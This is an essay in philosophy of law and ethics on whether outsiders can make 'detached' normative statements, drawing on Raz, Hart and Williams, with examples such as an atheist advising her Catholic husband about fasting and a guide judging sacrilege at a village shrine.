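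Williams states the principle behind this objection. Roughly, a person can correctly say that someone else has spoken truly only if she could say something equivalent herself. This principle looks like common sense, since "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

In Williams's counterexample, pupils at a school use the slang name "Weeds" for one of its buildings. Outsiders know of a rule that only members of the school may use the name. An outsider who used it would be passing himself off as a member, or would invite criticism. When a pupil called Smith says, "Robertson is at Weeds," the outsider knows which building Smith means and can see Robertson through the window. The outsider can't properly say "Robertson is at Weeds" himself, but he can say, "Smith said that Robertson is at Weeds, and what Smith said is true."

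Smith's statement is true because of where Robertson is, and Smith may make it because he belongs to the school. Only lack of membership stops the outsider from making it too. Williams thought the observer of the headman was in a similar position. She can't say "The boy is F", because she doesn't belong to the culture whose concept it is, but she can still recognise that the headman has spoken truly.

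Williams acknowledged a difference between the two cases. The outsider presumably has another name for the building, so he can say exactly where Robertson is without the slang. The observer has no independent word that picks out just what F picks out. She can only say "what they call F", which relies on the insiders' word. Williams nevertheless saw the ethical concept as "only a deeper example of the same thing". Moore (2003), in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection*, calls the analogy "infelicitous" for this reason. The pupils and the outsider know the same fact and differ only in how they may put it, whereas Williams had denied that anyone could restate a thick judgement in neutral terms.

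Moore does find the analogy helpful in one respect. The outsider can talk *about* the word "Weeds", and say that a sentence containing it is true, without using the word himself. Moore suggests that people can do something similar with concepts. The anthropologist can learn enough about the village to see that "The song is lewd" is a judgement its members are right to make, while only mentioning their concept. This recalls Hare's inverted commas, but Hare's man only alludes to what the gentry call best, whereas Williams's observer can also say that the insiders are right.

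### When the outsider can't agree

The outsider can easily agree with Smith because the pupils' slang is harmless. Hornsby (2001), in *Meaning and uselessness*, gives a similar example of a thirteen-year-old who calls a film "wicked", meaning very good. An adult who liked the film may feel silly using the word, but she can nod in agreement. She can't do the same when someone uses a racial slur, even if the person it is aimed at belongs to the group, because she would be endorsing the contempt. So an outsider can agree with some statements whose words she can't use herself, but not with others.

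"Lewd" could belong with either. If the anthropologist thinks the village's sexual morality makes people miserable, she may not want to agree when somebody calls a song lewd. She might say the statement is false, because it implies that singing the song is wrong and she thinks it isn't.

Williams considered this objection and compared it with the case of magic. If a villager says that a curse killed his goat, he makes a claim about causes, and an outsider can say that it is false even if the villager followed every local test for detecting curses. According to Williams, whether an outsider can also call "The song is lewd" false depends on what we take the villagers to be doing. If they are trying to discover truths about value that hold for everybody, their statement implies that the song is wrong, and the anthropologist can contradict it. But if their judgements are simply part of how they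 live, and they have never asked whether theirs is a good way to judge songs, they haven't committed themselves to an answer, so the statement can be true and the villagers can know that it is.

The second view suits Williams's hypertraditional society, which he admitted was artificial. It is less convincing about real villages because, as he also recognised, many traditional societies question their own practices to some degree. A mother who has argued with her daughter about whether lewd songs do any harm probably does mean that a song is wrong when she calls it lewd. The slang example shows that a statement can be true even though the observer can't make it herself, but not that a particular statement about a song is true.

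### The Catholic expert and the school slang

The Catholic expert tells her friend "You mustn't open it," using the same word his rabbi would use, while Williams's outsider can only say that Smith spoke truly. Part of the reason is that everyone uses "mustn't," Catholics included, and her friend can tell from his own question whose rules she is applying. No rule stops a Catholic from saying what Jewish law forbids, but "weeds" is the pupils' word, and a rule about who may say it keeps the outsider from using it.

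Williams claimed only that the outsider can't use the pupils' word "entirely in his own person and not playing a role", so the outsider could presumably use it when acting in a play. Raz's Catholic is neither acting nor speaking entirely for herself. If Raz was right about her, Williams's contrast between speaking in one's own person and playing a role leaves out a common way of talking.

It is less clear whether that way of talking extends to thick words like "lewd", which sound more like the speaker's own opinion. Philosophers took up the question later.

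## What a detached sentence means (1992 to 2020)

Even with a word as thin as "ought", it isn't obvious what a detached speaker has said. Suppose an atheist finds her Catholic husband cooking himself a large breakfast on Ash Wednesday, when the Catholic Church requires most healthy adults to fast. He has lost track of the date, so she tells him, "You ought to fast today." His priest would have used the same words, and meant them as a believer.

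It is hard to see how the atheist could assert the same thing as the priest without sharing his commitment to it, or how either could contradict the other if they assert different things. Shapiro called Raz's account of such cases "mysterious". Mullins explains that Shapiro took Raz to hold that the two sentences express the same proposition but are true under different conditions. On that view, the priest could say something false and the atheist something true while asserting the same thing. Kramer denies that Raz held this view, but Raz left others to work out what he should have held.

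### Understanding the fast without keeping it

The philosopher Roger Shiner, an early critic, doubted in *Norm and Nature* (1992) that the atheist fully understands what she is saying. He argued that a theory of law must "reproduce the way in which law functions in the lives" of people who take the internal point of view, a requirement he called the reproduction demand. He thought that those people are personally committed to the law's being justified, and that a theory of detached statements leaves that commitment out. He recognised that a statement from a point of view can draw on other people's commitments, but insisted that it involves less than full understanding.

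The atheist may know that her husband can have one full meal today and still not know what it is like to go hungry as a penance. *Shiner on 'Detached Legal Statements'* (1995), a defence of Raz, replies that she must understand how people ordinarily use words like "ought", including how believers use them to hold themselves to something, but that she can then state what the Church requires without endorsing it. The paper also questions whether a failure by Raz would show, as Shiner supposed, that positivists in general had failed.

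This seems a sufficient answer. Shiner's demand is about theories of law, and Raz's theory covers committed statements as well as detached ones, so he can describe the priest's commitment without sharing it. There may be something about penance that only a penitent understands, but the wife didn't need that kind of understanding to answer her husband's question about whether he could eat his breakfast.

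### If "ought" expresses acceptance

The legal philosopher Kevin Toh raised a different difficulty by asking what committed statements mean. In *Hart's Expressivism and His Benthamite Project* (2005), he read Hart as an expressivist. Expressivists hold that a normative sentence gets its meaning from an attitude it expresses, much as "Hurrah!" expresses delight without describing anything. On Toh's reading, someone who makes an internal statement of law expresses her acceptance of the norm she takes to be the rule of recognition. She also presupposes that people in her community generally accept and comply with that norm.

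This suits Hart's aims, because an attitude of acceptance moves people to act and is also an ordinary psychological fact. Toh thought expressivism could also explain a kind of dispute that Dworkin had used against positivists, in which lawyers agree about all the facts but disagree about what counts as law. One lawyer in effect says, "Let us follow the system with R1 at the top", and the other says the same about R2. They disagree about what to do, even if no fact about existing practice favours either.

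Hart probably would not have called this a legal dispute. He distinguished saying that a rule is valid from saying that the rule of recognition is a good one, and he called the second a statement of value. The two lawyers seem to be arguing about which legal system to have. If the judges are divided in the same way, they have no shared rule of recognition, which Hart thought the law of a modern state needed. Toh was willing to drop that requirement as long as people keep looking for a rule they can share.

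Detached statements are a more direct problem. If "You ought to fast today" expresses acceptance of the Church's rules, the atheist is insincere when she says it, which she isn't. An expressivist could say that the sentence means something different when she uses it, but then her statements couldn't contradict the priest's. Suppose the husband is sixty-five, and the priest, who thinks he is younger, tells him that he ought to fast. When his wife says, "No, he's too old," she contradicts the priest, and she is right.

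Finlay and Plunkett (2018), in *Quasi-Expressivism about Statements of Law*, apply this objection to legal statements and note that David Enoch had made a similar one. A historian can disagree with a Roman about what Roman law requires, though only the Roman accepts that law. They also consider an inverted-commas reply like Hare's, on which the outsider indirectly describes what insiders say. This reply doesn't help, because the atheist is disputing whether the fast applies to her husband, not what the priest said.

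The same difficulty arises when nobody is asserting anything. The husband may ask, "Ought I to fast today?" and reason, "If I ought to fast, I'd better cancel lunch." He hasn't yet accepted that he ought to fast, so he isn't expressing that attitude. Yet if his wife tells him that he ought to, he can conclude from the two sentences that he had better cancel lunch. He could hardly do so if "ought" had changed its meaning between them. Philosophers call this the Frege–Geach problem, and they still disagree about whether expressivists can solve it.

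In his doctoral dissertation, *Essays on Normativity and Describability of Law* (2003), Toh argued that his analysis of legal statements extends naturally to uncommitted uses of legal language by speakers like the atheist. He returned to the subject in a 2007 article on Raz. Carpentier reads Raz's detached statements as falling outside Hart's division between internal and external statements, and cites Toh's article as a rebuttal.

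An expressivist might say that the atheist expresses simulated acceptance, reasoning for a moment as if she endorsed the Church's rules. Mullins finds it plausible that detached speakers do something like this. But, following Toh's article, he warns that this account may require a developed folk psychology, a worked-out version of the everyday ideas we use to explain one another's minds. An expressivist would have to explain how simulated acceptance differs from real acceptance, and why someone expressing one can contradict someone expressing the other.

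Toh also defended *describability*, his term for the assumption that a theorist can adequately describe how normative talk works in purely descriptive language. This assumption challenges Raz's account, which explains a detached "ought" as a statement of what ought to be done from a certain point of view, and so uses another "ought" in the explanation. If Toh is right, someone should be able to explain what the atheist did at breakfast without using the word. Raz could answer that some normative ideas have no such explanation, but then his account does less to resolve the puzzle than it first seemed to.

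### Commitment as something speakers do

Many of Toh's opponents agree that a judge who states the law expresses acceptance of it, but they deny that this acceptance is part of what the sentence means. Mullins lists Kramer, Enoch and María Cristina Redondo among those who treat commitment as a matter of pragmatics (how people use sentences) rather than semantics (what sentences mean). In Paul Grice's well-known example of the difference, a referee who writes only that a philosophy student has beautiful handwriting suggests that the student is bad at philosophy, though the words don't mean that.

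On this view, the priest and the atheist say the same thing about the fast. The priest also conveys that he endorses the Church's rules, but the atheist conveys no endorsement to her husband because he knows what she thinks of the rules.

Similarly, a judge and a defence lawyer may both say in court that a statute is valid. The judge goes on to treat its validity as a reason for her decision, while the lawyer may only be warning her client. If the two meant different things by "valid", the warning would be of little use to the client, who needs to know what the judge will be talking about. Hart's own words support this reading. In a passage that Finlay and Plunkett quote, he wrote that to call a rule valid simply "means that it satisfies all the criteria provided by the rule of recognition". Against this, Toh cites a lecture in which Hart said that the primary function of legal words is not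 to describe, though Hart gave it in 1953, eight years before *The Concept of Law*.

Mullins argues that commitment behaves like Grice's implications in other ways. A speaker can take it back without contradicting herself, as in "Legally, you ought to inform the police, but I don't mean that you have any reason to." She can also add it without repeating herself. "Legally you must repay David, and I think you have good reason to" is sensible, whereas "He finished his dinner and he actually ate it all" is absurd. Mullins thinks the implication arises because people mostly use words like "ought" to direct others by rules they accept themselves. Hearers assume the usual case, just as someone who hears that a man opened a door assumes he used the handle.

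These examples sound natural partly because they include the word "legally". "You ought to fast today, but I don't mean that you have any reason to" is a stranger thing to say. A husband would be baffled to hear it from his priest, though from his atheist wife it would only seem a little pedantic. In ordinary detached talk, the hearer's knowledge of the speaker usually removes the implication. A stranger who overheard the wife say only "You ought to fast today" might well take her for a Catholic.

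Finlay and Plunkett explain in more detail how a purely factual statement could convey an attitude. They discuss only sentences that begin "It is the law that", and leave open whether their account extends further. In their view, such a sentence means that a certain rule passes the tests set by a legal system's rule of recognition. When it also expresses acceptance, it does so because of what the speaker leaves unsaid. They compare "In order to poison your enemy without detection, you ought to feed them arsenic" with "You ought to feed your enemy arsenic." Only the second sounds like encouragement. By leaving out the purpose, the speaker talks as if everyone present shared it. A judge who says "It is the law that…" without naming a legal system similarly talks as if everyone in court accepted the same one.

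They call this *quasi-expressivism* because it borrows expressivism's account of what speakers convey but rejects its account of what sentences mean. It also allows for speakers who neither name the system nor accept its rules. Professional thieves, for example, may debate property law to decide which of their activities to hide from the police. They needn't say whose law they mean, because only one legal system is in force where they work. If the account does extend to religious rules, the wife at breakfast needn't say whose rules she means either, because her husband's religion makes it obvious.

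The account can also explain how the wife guides her husband without endorsing anything. Finlay and Plunkett observe that learning that a rule meets tests he accepts will normally move a person to act, so telling him counts as a kind of recommendation. The wife's sentence works as advice because her *husband* accepts the Church's rules. The friend on the doorstep could guide his guest similarly, if she wanted to follow the household's rules. If the priest says the same sentence to a man who has left the Church, the man no longer accepts the rules, and the priest seems to be making a demand. Finlay and Plunkett compare this to people saying "We don't do that around here" to someone who has just done it.

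This works better for law than for religion. If the priest has said only that the Church has a rule requiring the husband to fast, the atheist must agree with him completely, and all she holds back is her acceptance. A lawyer can live with the equivalent result. As Finlay and Plunkett point out, the law of the United States once required people to return fugitive slaves to their owners, and we can say so while denying that anyone had a genuine reason to obey it, apart from prudence. But the priest would probably say that he was claiming more than the existence of a rule. He thinks the Church has the authority to bind her husband, and she thinks that is false. Finlay and Plunkett accept that many philosophers see moral claims in this way, and they reply that claims about law have no such ambition. (Enoch and Toh, meanwhile, have explored treating "legal" itself as a thick concept.)

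### Moving the "if"

McBride takes the other side of the dilemma and holds that the atheist and the priest assert different things. Raz had denied that detached statements are conditionals, but McBride thinks he was considering the wrong conditional. Let V be a code, such as the Church's rules. Let A stand for "you accept V", in the sense that you intend to act in accordance with it, and φ for "you fast today". O means "you ought". The two conditionals are then:

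- A → Oφ: if you accept V, you ought to fast.
- O(A → φ): you ought to (fast if you accept V).

The first has narrow scope, because the "ought" covers only the fasting. Like the conditional about the Orthodox Jew's umbrella, it would give the husband a real obligation just because he intends something. The second has wide scope, because the "ought" covers the whole conditional. O(A → φ) and A do not imply anything about whether he ought to fast. He can meet the requirement by fasting or by giving up his intention to live by the Church's rules. The requirement rules out only keeping the intention and eating the breakfast. McBride takes the atheist to be asserting the second conditional, while the priest simply asserts Oφ.

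The difference matters when V is the code of a man who intends to be a serial killer and φ is murdering several people. The narrow conditional implies that he ought to murder them, just as it implied that the sincere mafioso ought to kill informers. The wide one implies only that he ought not to have this intention and fail to kill. McBride adds that a norm against murder outweighs this requirement, so the man ought to meet the requirement by giving up the intention. If he is a psychopath who can't give it up, he ought to break the requirement by not killing anyone, even though he still intends to.

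McBride's conditional avoids the monstrous conclusion, but it still implies that the psychopath fails to meet some requirement by leaving his neighbours alive. McBride traces this requirement to rationality, since people who intend an end are irrational if they don't intend what they believe to be the necessary means. Whether anyone has a reason to be rational is a further question. McBride cites John Broome, who finds it plausible that people do but admits that he can't find an argument for it. The atheist probably had no view on this question.

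Luís Duarte d'Almeida, another critic of Raz, comes close to denying that detached statements tell anyone anything normative. In a remark McBride quotes, he calls them "either pointless or uninformative". The husband already knows that Catholics fast on Ash Wednesday, so he may have learned only the date. McBride replies, in discussing Raz's vegetarian, that a plain fact can bring someone under a requirement of this kind. Once the husband knows the date, he can't go on eating without acting against his own intention.

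McBride's analysis works less well for people who reject the code. In his example, a lawyer tells a client that he ought to pay £80 in income tax, and McBride reads this as "You ought to (pay £80 if you intend to conform with the law)". A client who never intended to conform meets this requirement even if he pays nothing. Yet if the lawyer heard that he hadn't paid, she would surely think he had failed to do what she said he ought to do. On McBride's analysis, Antigone would likewise not have acted contrary to a detached statement of her legal duty when she buried her brother, because she never intended to obey Creon.

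McBride's analysis also has trouble with disagreement. Suppose the atheist has forgotten the age limit and tells her sixty-five-year-old husband that he ought to fast. The priest says, "No, it isn't true that he ought to." On McBride's analysis, she has asserted O(A → φ) and the priest has denied Oφ, so both could be right. But the priest was plainly correcting her. Oddly, the problem disappears if the priest makes the mistake and she corrects him. Her denial of O(A → φ) then contradicts his assertion of Oφ, because on the usual logic of "ought", Oφ entails O(A → φ).

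### "According to the Church, you ought to fast"

A simpler proposal is that the detached sentence begins with an unspoken phrase, as in "According to V, you ought to fast." In symbols this is [V]Oφ, where [V] is an operator, an expression that applies to a whole sentence. *Shiner on ‘Detached Legal Statements’* quotes a passage in which Raz uses a similar phrase, saying that a full statement of law would begin "It is English law that".

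The "according to" operator handles the difficult cases better. According to the killer's code, he ought to murder several people, but nothing follows about what he ought to do, or even about whether he should be consistent. According to the tax law, the client ought to pay £80, and he has failed to do so, whatever he intended.

But [V]Oφ looks very much like a report. Raz's main argument against the sociological reading does not defeat it, because it reports what a body of rules requires rather than what anyone believes. Shapiro accepts something close to this. According to Carpentier, Shapiro thinks people who state the law from the legal point of view are describing that point of view without even pretending to share it, and he denies that their statements have the normative character Raz claimed.

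This is less of a concession than it sounds under the standard linguistic theory of words like "ought", which the linguist Angelika Kratzer popularised and Mullins adopts. On that theory, an "ought" always depends on certain facts and a standard, both supplied by the context. The standard ranks the possibilities that the facts leave open. When a baseball pitcher has thrown four balls, a spectator may say, "It ought to be a walk." This is true because, given the four balls, the batter walks in every possibility that the rules of baseball rank highest. At breakfast, the facts are that today is Ash Wednesday and that the husband is a healthy fifty-year-old Catholic. The standard is the Church's rules, and he fasts in every possibility they rank highest.

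The theory also explains why detached reasoning combines someone else's rules with the actual facts, as it did at Raz's dinner party. The Church's rules don't mention the husband or today's date. If the sentence merely had "according to V" in front of it, it would be unclear why the conclusion could include either of them.

If the theory is right, the priest's "ought" depends on a standard as much as the atheist's does. When they disagree about whether a man of sixty-five must fast, both are using the Church's standard, so they contradict each other. If the priest then insists that the husband really ought to fast, he has probably moved to the standard he thinks people should ultimately live by. The atheist can reject that claim without taking back what she said about the Church. This deals with the complaint that the priest was claiming more than the existence of a rule, since he can use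 "ought" for either claim.

The operator reading turns the content of a detached statement into a kind of report, but people can use a report to do more than inform someone. Mullins borrows an example from Bulygin: a babysitter tells a child, "You ought to go to bed now." She is describing an order the parents gave earlier and also directing the child to obey it. She could do both even if she thought the bedtime was ridiculous.

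The table compares what each account implies when the atheist tells her husband, "You ought to fast today."

| Account | Meaning | Commitment | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressivism, as in Toh's reading of Hart | It expresses acceptance of the Church's rules, or perhaps simulated acceptance | Part of the meaning | Hard to explain, because "ought" also occurs in questions and after "if" |
| Finlay and Plunkett, extended from law to religion | A rule that he fast passes the Church's tests | The priest conveys it by how he speaks, and she doesn't | He learns what a rule he accepts requires, and not that he really ought to fast |
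| Narrow conditional, A → Oφ | If he accepts the code, he ought to fast | She needn't accept the code, but can't avoid the conclusion | He accepts it, so he really ought to fast, and a sincere killer ought to kill |
| McBride's wide conditional, O(A → φ) | He ought to (fast if he accepts the code) | The priest asserts something different, Oφ | He must fast or give up the code |
| Operator, [V]Oφ, with Mullins's account of commitment | By the Church's standard, he ought to fast | Hearers assume it unless they know better | More follows about what the Church requires, but nothing about what he really ought to do |

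## Whether detached speech works for thick ethical concepts (2003 to 2026)

When the atheist told her husband that he ought to fast, he took it as a reminder. If she had said "It would be gluttonous to eat all that today", he might have asked why she objected to his breakfast. "Gluttonous" is a thick word, and it sounds like her own opinion of him even though he knows she doesn't accept the Church's rules. Raz's Catholic expert and dinner guest avoided this problem by using "mustn't" and "shouldn't".

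Philosophers who compare law with thick ethical concepts have mostly used the ethical concepts to explain law. Topham (2016), in *Thick and Thin Concepts in Law*, likens Hart's internal point of view to the outlook that Williams thought an observer must understand to apply a community's concepts. Enoch and Toh (2013), in *Legal as a Thick Concept*, argue that "legally valid" is itself a thick concept. They also suggest, less confidently, that legal examples might help explain thick concepts in general. Raz's detached statements are an obvious example to try, but most of the arguments that bear on whether they work for words like "gluttonous" come from philosophers writing about ethics, not law.

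### "Legal" as a thick word

Someone who says a woman was courageous to stand up to her boss is saying that the woman overcame some fear. According to Enoch and Toh, the speaker also accepts a more general judgement, perhaps that overcoming fear is often the thing to do. They think "legal" works in much the same way. Someone who calls an act legal says that it meets certain tests, which depend on social facts and vary from country to country. She may also commit herself to the view that officials have a reason to permit acts that meet those tests.

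This would explain why people who state the law seem both to report facts and to take sides. But Kelsen's anarchist professor thinks that officials have no such reason, so if the judgement about officials is part of what "legal" means, he must think that every sentence in his textbook that calls something legal is false. Perhaps, though, speakers only presuppose the judgement. Topham draws on the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's point that people can presuppose something for convenience in a conversation without believing it. The professor and a loyal judge could then mean the same thing by "legal", though only the judge would believe what they both presuppose.

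Philosophers disagree about how far an outsider must share insiders' commitments to understand their concepts. An observer can learn to apply "physically strenuous" without knowing whether anyone admires strenuous activity, but she probably can't learn "courageous" that way. Topham reads both Dworkin and Raz as treating "legal" more like "courageous". On this reading, Dworkin thinks an outsider who lacks the insiders' commitment will have only a limited understanding of what the law requires, while Raz thinks she can take on the commitment for the length of a conversation and understand the law accurately.

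If Enoch and Toh are right that "legal" is a thick word, lawyers use at least one thick word in a detached way every day. But "legal" carries very little praise. People can call a tax dodge "perfectly legal" in disgust without seeming to contradict themselves. The names of crimes are a harder test, and Topham counts murder, theft and fraud among the law's thick concepts. Suppose a man has smothered his dying wife because she begged him to. His lawyer thinks he acted out of love and did nothing wrong, but she tells him, "I'm afraid it's murder." He probably won't think she is condemning him.

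She can say this partly because the courts have given "murder" a definition that doesn't depend on what she thinks of him. In English law, for instance, a murderer needn't have felt ill will towards the victim. Few thick words outside the law have an official definition, so the lawyer's success with "murder" doesn't show that the wife could have succeeded with "gluttonous".

### Borrowing an outlook

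Moore (2006), in *Maxims and thick ethical concepts*, distinguished an engaged from a disengaged grasp of a thick concept. Villagers who call songs lewd have an engaged grasp of "lewd" because they share the concerns that give the concept its point and are ready to apply it themselves. An anthropologist who lives among them has a disengaged grasp if she understands the word but wouldn't apply it on her own account.

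Three years earlier, in his paper on Williams, Moore had argued that nobody can use a thick concept without taking on practical commitments. He contrasted thick concepts with those of Euclidean geometry, which anyone can still use to prove theorems as pure theory, even though we now know that physical space isn't Euclidean.

Moore used a comparison with time to explain what someone who no longer shares an outlook can still recognize. Before 1969, people knew that nobody had ever walked on the moon. We can see that they knew it, but we can't truly say "Nobody has ever walked on the moon", because we are speaking later. Similarly, someone who has given up the idea of chastity may see that people who had it knew things she can no longer judge for herself. Moore admitted that the cases differ, because we can still say the sentence about the moon, though falsely, whereas she can use the concept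 of chastity only "as part of playing a rôle".

This seems to leave no room for a sincere detached use of "lewd", since the anthropologist either takes on the villagers' commitments or is acting. But Thomas, in a reply also called *Maxims and Thick Ethical Concepts*, reads Moore's later position more narrowly, as conceding that possessing a concept in the context of a social practice brings commitments, including practical ones. A village girl who learns that her song is lewd has to stop singing it or face her mother, while an anthropologist who learns this only has to record it. If the commitments come from living in the practice, the anthropologist could use the concept without them.

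Moore could reply that she is then only talking about the villagers' concept, not using it. That seems right about what she writes in her notebook, but wrong if she warns a visiting singer, "Leave out the third verse, it's lewd." She has then applied the word to a verse the villagers haven't heard, to tell someone what to do.

Williams said more in his later work about how an outsider can think this way. Queloz (2024), in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance*, brings together his remarks on the "ethnographic stance", which involves understanding other people's reasons from the inside without sharing them. An ethnographer can come to think as her hosts do and go through their deliberations herself, although in the end the thoughts aren't hers. Williams called this identification "temporary and, as it were, feigned". Queloz compares it to an actor taking on the rage of Menelaus without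 the rage becoming the actor's own. A good adviser does something similar when she takes the words "If I were you" seriously.

Queloz also explains why this takes work. Someone who believes that every human being deserves equal consideration reasons from that belief, not from the premise that she wants people to have it. Her desire for equality shows in what she notices and what she gives weight to. An outsider without that desire to guide her has to find out what insiders care about and build a mental model of it, so she needs a more explicit grasp of their motives than they need themselves.

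This fits Raz's claim that detached statements aren't reports of what people believe. An outsider who has taken up the stance at a holy place reasons from "This place is holy" rather than "They revere this place", just as Raz's dinner guest reasoned from "You ought not to eat meat". But Queloz is describing how people think, whereas Raz was describing how they talk. An ethnographer could reason exactly as her hosts do and still find that everyone takes her conclusion for her own opinion when she says it aloud.

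### A scooter in the park

In his 1958 essay, Hart imagined a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. He thought the rule plainly applies to cars, but that it is unclear whether it applies to bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Suppose a Danish lawyer is visiting an English friend who wants to ride his electric scooter through a park with this rule. She thinks the ban is silly, but he asks her whether it applies to him.

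She would start with the wording of the by-law, which may define "vehicle" or list exceptions. If it doesn't, she would look for a ruling on scooters or something similar from a court whose decisions are binding here. A dictionary might mislead her. Topham suggests that an outside observer could discover a country's rule of recognition and still not know what counts as a vehicle under its Road Traffic Act. Topham cites *Garner v Burr*, a 1951 English case in which a man had put iron wheels on a poultry shed and towed it along a road behind a tractor. The court decided that the shed was a vehicle. The regulations required vehicles to have pneumatic tyres, partly to protect road surfaces, and iron wheels damage a road whatever they carry.

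So the lawyer may have to ask what the park's ban is for. The scooter is probably allowed if the council wanted quiet, but probably not if it wanted small children to run about safely. She can work this out even if she thinks parks should be noisy and parents worry too much. If she tells her friend, "You can't ride it here, it's a vehicle," he won't think she has anything against scooters.

### A camera at the shrine

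Suppose a guide from the city has spent several years taking walkers through a mountain village with a small shrine. She isn't a believer. The villagers call it sacrilege to sit with one's back to the shrine or to take a pebble from its floor. They once let a painter make a picture of it, after he had fasted for a day. A walker asks the guide whether it would be sacrilege to photograph the shrine, a question nobody has asked before.

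There is no by-law, and the examples fit more than one idea. Perhaps the villagers think nobody may carry away any part of the shrine. A photograph might then count as taking something, like the pebble, but so would the painting. Or perhaps they care about humility. The painter showed it by fasting, whereas someone who pockets a pebble as a souvenir, or takes a quick picture on the way to lunch, does not. On that view, a woman who prays at the shrine and then photographs it for her bedridden mother may be doing nothing wrong.

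To decide which idea is right, the guide needs a sense of what the villagers find humble and what presumptuous. Williams asked for this sort of imaginative grasp, and if McDowell was right, no list of past verdicts can replace it. The guide doesn't have to believe the shrine is holy. If she understands the villagers well enough, she can tell the walker, "Don't, it would be sacrilege," and he can rely on her answer much as the scooter's owner relied on the lawyer's.

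### Concepts that nobody enacted

The lawyer can say what would make her answer correct, because the courts' rule of recognition settles which by-laws are valid. Some religions define sacrilege in their own law, so an outsider could look it up. But no authority made the concept these villagers use, so it is less clear what would make the guide's answer correct.

Raz's Catholic expert had centuries of texts and rulings to work from, which makes her more like the lawyer than the guide. Raz's other example has no such texts or rulings, since nobody enacted vegetarianism, but the dinner guest could still say what, from a vegetarian's point of view, his friend shouldn't eat. The shoe rule didn't depend on a rule of recognition either. So outsiders can make detached statements about rules that have no official source. They do need a point of view definite enough for them to get wrong, and the guide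 could get the villagers' view of pebbles wrong.

Detached speakers have more reason to identify their sources when insiders disagree. Davis (2022), in *Thick concepts and reasons for action*, notes that some philosophers think it typical of evaluative concepts that competent users can reasonably disagree about whether one applies. If half the villagers would call the photograph sacrilege and half wouldn't, there may be no single point of view for the guide to speak from, and she may have to specify whose view she is reporting, for example by saying, "The older families would call it sacrilege."

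Lawyers can have the same trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nature of Law* raises the possibility that a norm's legal validity depends partly on its content. If it does, two lawyers who agree about every enactment and ruling could still disagree about what the law is. Unlike the villagers, though, they can usually take the dispute to a court.

### Evaluation in new cases

Comparing a hard question about sacrilege with an easy one about law exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of outsider. The guide had to think about humility to answer the walker, whereas a lawyer can often answer a new question from the text alone. But the guide could have answered at once if the walker had asked whether he might spit on the shrine. And the lawyer had to think about quiet and safety once the wording of the by-law no longer settled the question, as the judges had to think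 about road surfaces.

If Dworkin was right about hard cases, a foreign lawyer may also have to reason with moral values she doesn't share. Many people think lawyers can do this, and if they can, the need for evaluation doesn't by itself rule out detached statements about sacrilege.

The lawyer and the guide still differ in what they can do after someone decides a disputed case. Hart thought that when existing law doesn't settle a case, a judge has to choose, and that in choosing she makes law. Once a court with the right authority has ruled that scooters are vehicles, a lawyer who thinks the ruling idiotic can just report it. But if the village headman announces that photographs aren't sacrilege, the other villagers may think he is mistaken, and by the standards they all share, they may be right. So the guide can't simply report his verdict. She has to keep using her own understanding of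 why the villagers care about the shrine, which makes her job harder than the lawyer's even after someone has answered the question.

### Finding someone who knows

Raz called the Catholic friend an expert in Rabbinical law, and rabbis could check this by examining her on the texts. A client can look up a lawyer's qualifications and complain to a professional body if the advice is bad, but no one issues qualifications in judging what is lewd.

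Villagers do trust some people's judgement, though. A mother who is unsure about a song might ask her aunt. An outsider can also test her understanding by arguing with the villagers. If the anthropologist says that a doubtful song isn't lewd and they come to agree, without her trying to change their values, she has good evidence that she understands their concept. The friend on the doorstep had no qualifications either, except that he had been to the house before.

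The lack of recognised experts matters more to the person who asks for advice. A client can reasonably trust a lawyer he has just met, but the walker has only the guide's word that she understands the shrine. The villagers might say that no unbeliever can speak about sacrilege. They may mean that it isn't the guide's place, in which case she may be rude and still right, like an outsider who says "Weeds". But if they mean that only the devout can tell what is sacrilege, several years of correct answers from her would be strong evidence against them.

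### Words that sound like blame

None of this explains why the husband would take offence at "gluttonous" but not at "ought". He may do so because people with no religion also call one another gluttonous. He could hear the word as the Church's judgment or as his wife's own, and the second reading was more natural at breakfast.

"Sacrilege" should then be easier to use in a detached way. An atheist has little use for the word in giving her own views, so her hearers will look for someone else's religion to connect it with. The guide can sensibly say "It would be sacrilege, though I see no harm in it", but "It would be cruel, though I see no harm in it" sounds callous. Suppose the villagers think it cruel to geld a horse but not to whip one. If the guide tells a visiting vet that gelding the horse would be cruel, he will think she is against gelding, unless she adds "to people here". The lawyer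 who said "murder" had less need to add something like this, because her client knew he was getting legal advice.

If this is right, outsiders can most easily make detached statements with concepts foreign to them, which are often the ones they find hardest to understand. They may understand a concept close to one of their own very well and still have trouble saying whose judgement they are giving when they use it.

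Many thick words can express praise in one context and blame in another, but this doesn't show that they can be used in a detached way. Davis gives the example of "extravagant", which usually expresses blame. People worry about being extravagant with money, but a Christmas pantomime would be poorer without extravagant costumes. Someone who praises the costumes is still giving her own judgement, whereas a detached speaker gives none of her own.

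A few words express contempt whatever the speaker's intentions. An expert on a racist sect could tell a member whom its rules forbid him to marry, but if she used the sect's slur, she would be insulting people herself. Most thick words aren't like this, and whether an outsider can use them depends a good deal on who is asking. When a lawyer asked Oscar Wilde about a short story, Wilde was willing to call it horrible but not blasphemous, which he said was not a word of his. He surely knew which stories his contemporaries called blasphemous, but the lawyer wanted Wilde's own opinion, and a plain "yes" would have given him one. If a vicar had asked whether the story was suitable for the parish magazine, Wilde could have said "No, it's blasphemous" without expressing his own opinion of it.

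### Whether the outsider must admit a reason

The walker may ask the guide, "So have I got a reason not to take the picture?" Davis distinguishes between a reason as a fact that favours doing something and a reason as whatever explains why someone did it. If the villagers smash a camera because they think its owner has committed sacrilege, their belief explains what they did, whether or not anything favoured doing it. The walker wants to know whether anything favours leaving his camera in his bag.

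Simon Blackburn has argued that it is dangerous to accept judgements made with thick words too easily. If such judgements can be true, and true ones give people reasons, then anyone who admits that a certain life is chaste must also admit that there is some reason to live it. Like Hare, Blackburn would separate a word's description from the attitude that goes with it, so that we can accept the description and still criticise the attitude. That would suit the guide, but it requires a neutral description, which McDowell and Williams doubted she could find.

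Williams could avoid the conclusion without separating the two. Queloz explains that, for Williams, someone has a reason to do something only if sound reasoning could lead him to it from his existing motivations, which include loyalties and commitments as well as desires. Villagers who revere the shrine meet this condition, but the walker may not. The guide can therefore agree that a photograph would be sacrilege, and that the villagers have a reason not to take one, while denying that the walker has the same reason. He may have a different reason, such as not wanting to hurt people who have just given him lunch, and if so she can remind him of it in her own voice.

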